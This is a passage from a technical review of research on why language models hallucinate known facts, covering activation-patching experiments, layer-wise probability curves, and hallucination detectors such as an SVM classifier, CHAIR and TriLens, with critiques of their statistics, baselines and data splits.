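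Marín then copied the residual stream from the run with the correct answer into the run with the wrong one, a single layer at a time. On a scale where 1 is full recovery of the correct token, the average effect in LLaMA-2 13B was about 0. In Mistral 7B it reached 0.32 on questions that required a specialized rule, but with a standard deviation of 0.96. A third model, StableLM-2, seemed to recover fully at every layer, even the first, but Marín excluded it because the code had copied states from the wrong place.

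The lack of recovery is hard to interpret. If the two runs differ only in their final token, the states at all earlier positions are identical, because each position depends only on itself and those before it. Copying the complete state at the final position, at any layer, would then reproduce the correct run exactly. An average recovery near zero suggests that the copied state did not include everything that differed. This could be because Marín's sample answers are a sentence or longer, so the earlier words of the wrong answer would still be in place.

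Free and forced answers differ in a more basic way, because a model that hallucinates freely selects the wrong token itself, from its state at the end of the prompt. Supplying that token skips the selection, so the measurements show how the model handles text that it might never have written. The supplied correct and hallucinated answers can also differ in wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that, on one widely used test set, simply comparing the texts separated hallucinated from correct answers almost perfectly, without looking inside any model. Marín does not claim that the results from forced answers carry over to free generation.

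In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) patched freely generated answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each of 61 prompts 20 times with some randomness, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and hallucinated answers. Akarlar copied the model's internal states between correct and hallucinated runs, one layer at a time, with 24 trials per layer. Copying from a correct run into a hallucinated one corrected the answer in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% when the model answered again without patching. Copying in the other direction made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials.

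Akarlar concludes that a model slips into a hallucination easily but is hard to correct. But the control experiments cover only the correcting direction, so they don't rule out that almost any disturbance would spoil a correct run. The estimates are also noisy, since the paper gives 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3% for what appears to be the same correction at layer 20. Akarlar also copied the residual stream after the first token, when the wrong word could already be in the text. Ruscio and Thompson intervened before the answer began, which may be why copying it at a single layer worked so much better for them.

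### How far the later tests support the 2024 account

The best-supported explanation is that the model extracts too little information before the last layers. On prompts that differ only in format, replacing the state that enters the late layers usually restores the correct first token. In most failures, the right answer has too little support, rather than the wrong answer having too much.

The late MLP blocks can clearly carry support for the correct token, but it is unclear whether they suppress it on failing prompts. Ruscio and Thompson copied the blocks' outputs only from successful prompts to failing ones, which would help in the same way if the original outputs had merely failed to promote the correct token. A better test would remove the late MLP outputs on a failing prompt and see whether the correct token returns, or copy those outputs into a successful run and see whether it disappears.

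Their transfers also don't test whether the model parses the subject badly, since the question stays the same and the copied states all come from the last token. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) provides some evidence on this. It checked whether the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary while the model was gathering information about the subject. In some errors the answer did not rank that high, and the early and middle MLP blocks had added much less information about it than in correct cases. In others that stage worked normally, and the paper traces the error to attention in the upper layers failing to pick out the right attribute, whereas Jiang and colleagues trace it to the MLP blocks.

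A low rank at the subject could also mean that the model never learned the fact. Pairs of rewordings like those of 2024, where the model answers one wording correctly and fails on the other, would rule this out in most cases. If copying only the states at Barrow's name from the successful prompt into the failing one restored "mathematics", the failure would come from how the model processed the name. Otherwise, the model probably identified Barrow correctly and lost the answer later.

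## Detecting hallucinations from the curves

A detector can work without an explanation of why recall fails, as long as right and wrong answers differ in some measurable way. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the output token's curve differs enough to tell them apart.

### The classifier

Their method has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and note the first token it outputs.
2. Read that token's probability at every layer, at the last position of the prompt, with the logit lens, the tuned lens or both.
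3. Put the readings into a vector. With 32 layers, this gives 32 numbers for one lens and 64 for both.
4. Pass the vector to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which labels the answer correct or hallucinated.

For the Barrow prompt ending in "It is", the vector holds the successive probabilities of "not". In its linear form, a support vector machine computes

f(p) = w · p + b

where p is the vector of readings, and the sign of f(p) decides the label. Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that the boundary between the two groups of examples has the widest possible margin, with a penalty for examples that end up on the wrong side. Jiang and colleagues shuffled all their curves, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%.

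The method needs the model's internal states, so it doesn't work on models that companies offer only through an interface. Once trained, it doesn't need the correct answer, a second attempt at the question or an outside source. Training it requires answers already marked as right or wrong, and the tuned lens has to be trained separately for each model.

The test accuracies were:

| Curves used | Llama2-7B-chat | Llama2-13B-chat | OPT-6.7B | Pythia-6.9B |
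|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lenses | 87.9% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| Tuned lens only | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Logit lens only | 83.9% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The 88% in the paper's abstract is therefore the best of twelve results. Compared with the better single lens, using both lenses adds 2.5 to 3 percentage points for the two Llama models, less than one for OPT and nothing for Pythia. Jiang and colleagues don't report the size of the test set or results from repeated splits. Even if the test set were a fifth of all 30,000 prompts, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so OPT's small gain may be noise.

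### What 88% accuracy means

Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of the test answers were wrong, which makes the classifier's accuracy hard to judge. If 88% of the answers were correct, a program that called every answer correct would do just as well. Their way of selecting facts may rule this out. If a fact has four wordings and the model gets some right and some wrong, one to three of its answers are wrong. If the data contained only such facts, with all their wordings, always choosing the more common label would score at most 75%. With matched pairs of right and wrong answers, it would score 50%. But they describe the classifier's data only as all the curves obtained, which could also include facts that the model always gets right.

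The vector also includes the probability at the last layer, which tends to be lower for hallucinated tokens, so a classifier could do fairly well with this number alone. Jiang and colleagues don't report how well such a classifier does, so it's unclear how much the rest of the curve adds.

Work on other datasets suggests that the last layer is a strong baseline. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, scored free answers by how concentrated the output probabilities are at the first token with real content:

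φ = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the K = 100 most probable tokens, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. φ is 1 when one token has all the probability (H = 0) and 0 when all 100 are equally probable.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across three models of seven to eight billion parameters, φ averaged 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. Sampling ten more answers and checking whether they agree in meaning did slightly worse, at 0.839 and 0.748. These figures can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 88%, and the errors include facts that the models never learned. But φ needs only one line of arithmetic and no training, so it is a baseline that a detector based on 32 layers should have to beat.

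Reading only the first token is probably sensible, because *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first token of a hallucinated passage is easier to detect than later tokens. It also found that entropy separates the first token best among the output-based signals it tested.

The random split is a more serious problem. Each fact appears in up to four wordings, and each wording is used for hundreds of subjects on average. The test set therefore contains facts that also appear in the training set in other wordings, and it almost certainly contains no new wordings. If the model usually fails on prompts ending in "It is", the classifier can learn what curves look like after "It is" and label them as hallucinations. It may also rely on the early rise typical of common words.

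Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such shortcuts can predict hallucinations. They used a small text encoder, with no access to Llama-3-8B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. One of their datasets was ParaRel, the set of paraphrased fact statements that COUNTERFACT draws on.

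| Predictor on ParaRel | AUROC, original split | AUROC, separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama-3-8B's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| First-token confidence | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| First-token confidence, with an instruction to answer in one word | 0.69 | 0.73 |

In the original split, the question text was almost as informative as the model's internal states, because Llama-3-8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. When the training and test questions came from different domains, both predictors lost much or most of their advantage over guessing. The 2024 classifier might lose less, because a curve of 32 probabilities contains much less information about the question than a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The existing data are sufficient to check this by testing the classifier on relations left out of training.

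It is also unclear which classifier produced the numbers. Jiang and colleagues call it linear, but they also report using the SVC class from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, with its default settings. According to the documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC*, the default kernel is "rbf", which is not linear. It measures the similarity of two curves u and v as

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

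and labels a new curve mostly by its resemblance to particular training curves. They may have changed the kernel and left the other settings alone. If they didn't, the random split matters more, since a classifier that works by resemblance benefits directly from having seen the same wording or fact before. The result would also not show that the two kinds of curve can be separated by a simple weighting of layers.

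Finally, a detector's usefulness depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose it catches 88% of hallucinations and clears 88% of right answers. Among 1,000 answers with 100 hallucinations, it catches 88 hallucinations but also flags 108 of the 900 right answers, so only 45% of its 196 flags are correct. If half of the 1,000 answers were hallucinations, 88% of its flags would be correct.

A false alarm does more harm if the system refuses to answer than if it rephrases the question and asks again, which makes sense when the model knows the fact and does little harm. A deployed detector would also be used on questions about facts the model never learned, and the 2024 experiment doesn't show how it would label those.

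### Later detectors

Two later detectors also use layer-by-layer data from the model. CHAIR, by Sun, chooses between ready-made answers. It tracks an answer's summed log-probability across the layers and summarizes the resulting curve with six numbers: the model's final score and the curve's mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and slope. A logistic regression with seven parameters uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

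Sun tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which a true answer gets the highest score:

| Model | Final-layer score | DoLa | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

DoLa, an older method, contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of one earlier layer. CHAIR achieved a stable gain with about 15 labelled questions, and its median gain on Llama-3 was 6 points over 50 random draws.

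Unlike the 2024 paper, this one compares the layer-wise features with the final-layer score, and the features give some improvement. Part of that improvement may be a correction for length, because a summed log-probability penalizes long answers. If a 4-token answer scores −12 and a 12-token answer scores −24, the short one has the higher sum, although the long one has the better average per token (−2 against −3). In the lower layers, as Sun points out, the trace is flat at a level set mainly by the number of tokens, so its minimum roughly measures length. CHAIR then rescales the six features by their own smallest and largest values, which turns the final score into something close to a per-token score. Sun doesn't compare CHAIR with a plain per-token score, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the shape of the trace.

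The same doubt applies to the transfer between benchmarks. A classifier trained on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, raised Llama-3's MC1 on TruthfulQA by 9 points, compared with 11 for one trained on TruthfulQA itself. The classifier trained on TruthfulQA gained 2 points on MMLU. For Mistral, training on MMLU raised MC1 on TruthfulQA by 5 points, and neither classifier gained more than 1 point on MMLU. Sun takes the good transfer to TruthfulQA as a sign that the trace reflects the model rather than the dataset, but a built-in length correction would transfer too. It is also unclear how much Llama-3 gains when the classifier is both trained and tested on MMLU, since the paper reports 3 points in one table and 11 in another.

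*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) records uncertainty instead of the probability of one token. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and keeps only the entropy of each reading. A model with 32 layers yields 96 numbers, which go into a small neural network. The paper tests three models of seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a split that keeps related examples together.

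| Detector | What it reads | AUROC, range over 12 model–benchmark pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how improbable the text is to the model | 0.53–0.75 |
| Length-normalized entropy | average output uncertainty | 0.59–0.74 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states from selected layers | 0.70–0.83 |
| ICR Probe | one measure per layer of how the residual stream changes | 0.74–0.84 |
| TriLens, residual stream only | one entropy per layer | 0.76–0.91 |
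| TriLens, complete | three entropies per layer | 0.81–0.94 |

TriLens was the best of the compared detectors in 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.83 and TriLens 0.81.

The most informative layer varied widely between models and benchmarks. In Llama-3-8B, it was layer 10 or 11 on two benchmarks and the last layer on the other two. In Gemma-2-9B, it was layer 1 or 2 on the first pair and layer 40 of 42 on the second. A detector that relied on a jump near layer 20 would not work for every model and task.

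TriviaQA is the closest to the 2024 task, because its questions come without a passage. There, the last layer's entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Llama-3-8B and 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the residual stream's entropy at every layer raised these only to 0.85 and 0.76, so if the 2024 curves behave similarly, most of their accuracy comes from the end of the curve. Adding the attention and MLP readings raised the AUROCs further, to 0.89 and 0.81.

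TriLens runs the model over a finished sequence, and at least on HaluEval the benchmark supplies both the right and the hallucinated answers. As with the forced answers in Marín's experiments, the model may never have produced these texts itself, and the right answers may differ in style from the hallucinated ones. With Gemma-2-9B, layer 1 alone separated right from wrong answers on HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.70, and layer 2 did so on SQuAD2 with 0.75. By these layers the model has done little beyond processing the words, so the right and wrong answers probably differ in surface features.

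TriLens also transferred well. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 when they used the same benchmark for both. In contrast, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the detectors it examined beat guessing on unfamiliar data. That paper studied hallucinations in general and says detectors for a narrower kind of error might do better. Hallucinations on known facts are a narrower kind, but nobody has tested the 2024 classifier on a second dataset.

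### Recall and truth

The classifier may also be detecting whether the model is drawing on what it has stored about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Cheang and colleagues argue that this is what internal signals show. If they are right, a detector should catch errors the model makes without drawing on that stored information, and miss errors that come from a real but misleading association.

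They tested this by training detectors separately on associated errors, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, and on unassociated ones. The questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. For each kind of error, the training set had 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and the test set had 200 of each:

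| Signal (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's final state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal worked well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the answer's probability was no better than chance, and the best probe was only moderately useful. Mistral-7B gave similar results, with the last-token probe scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

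A detector can score well overall despite this weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in Llama-3-8B, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score about 0.89 overall. The errors it missed would also be concentrated in the subjects people ask about most, because associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

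The difference also limits how well training can fix the problem. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training with associated errors, it declined only 33%.

Applying this to the 2024 classifier is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues did not test probability curves or restrict the errors to facts that the model knows. Their last-token probe also read only the final layer, so a curve over all layers could contain information that was not available to the probe.

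Known-fact hallucinations may be harder to detect than the average error in their data. The subject's popularity alone identified unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, which suggests that many of these errors are easy to spot because the subject is obscure. Each of the 2024 pairs has a right and a wrong answer about the same subject, so obscurity can't distinguish them. On the other hand, the uncertain and irrelevant replies among the 2024 errors probably depend little on the subject and should be easier to catch than a wrong name. The classifier's accuracy on each type of error would show whether the 88% comes mostly from catching such replies, but Jiang and colleagues report only the overall figure.

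One way around the problem is to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, asked models which of two people fit a short description. One description was of a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton was associated with the All-Stars.

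The researchers then measured how much more often a model mentions a keyword when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The average difference was 0.34 for questions the model got wrong and 0.32 for those it got right. Strong associations are therefore about as common with wrong answers as with right ones, as Cheang and colleagues' account would predict.

Their detector removes the keyword that most affects the choice and has the model answer again. A wrong answer often changes to the right one, while a right answer more often becomes uncertain. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about facts that the model had shown it knew. It needs extra runs of the model and two candidate answers to compare. An open question, such as the one about Barrow's field, does not provide those candidates.
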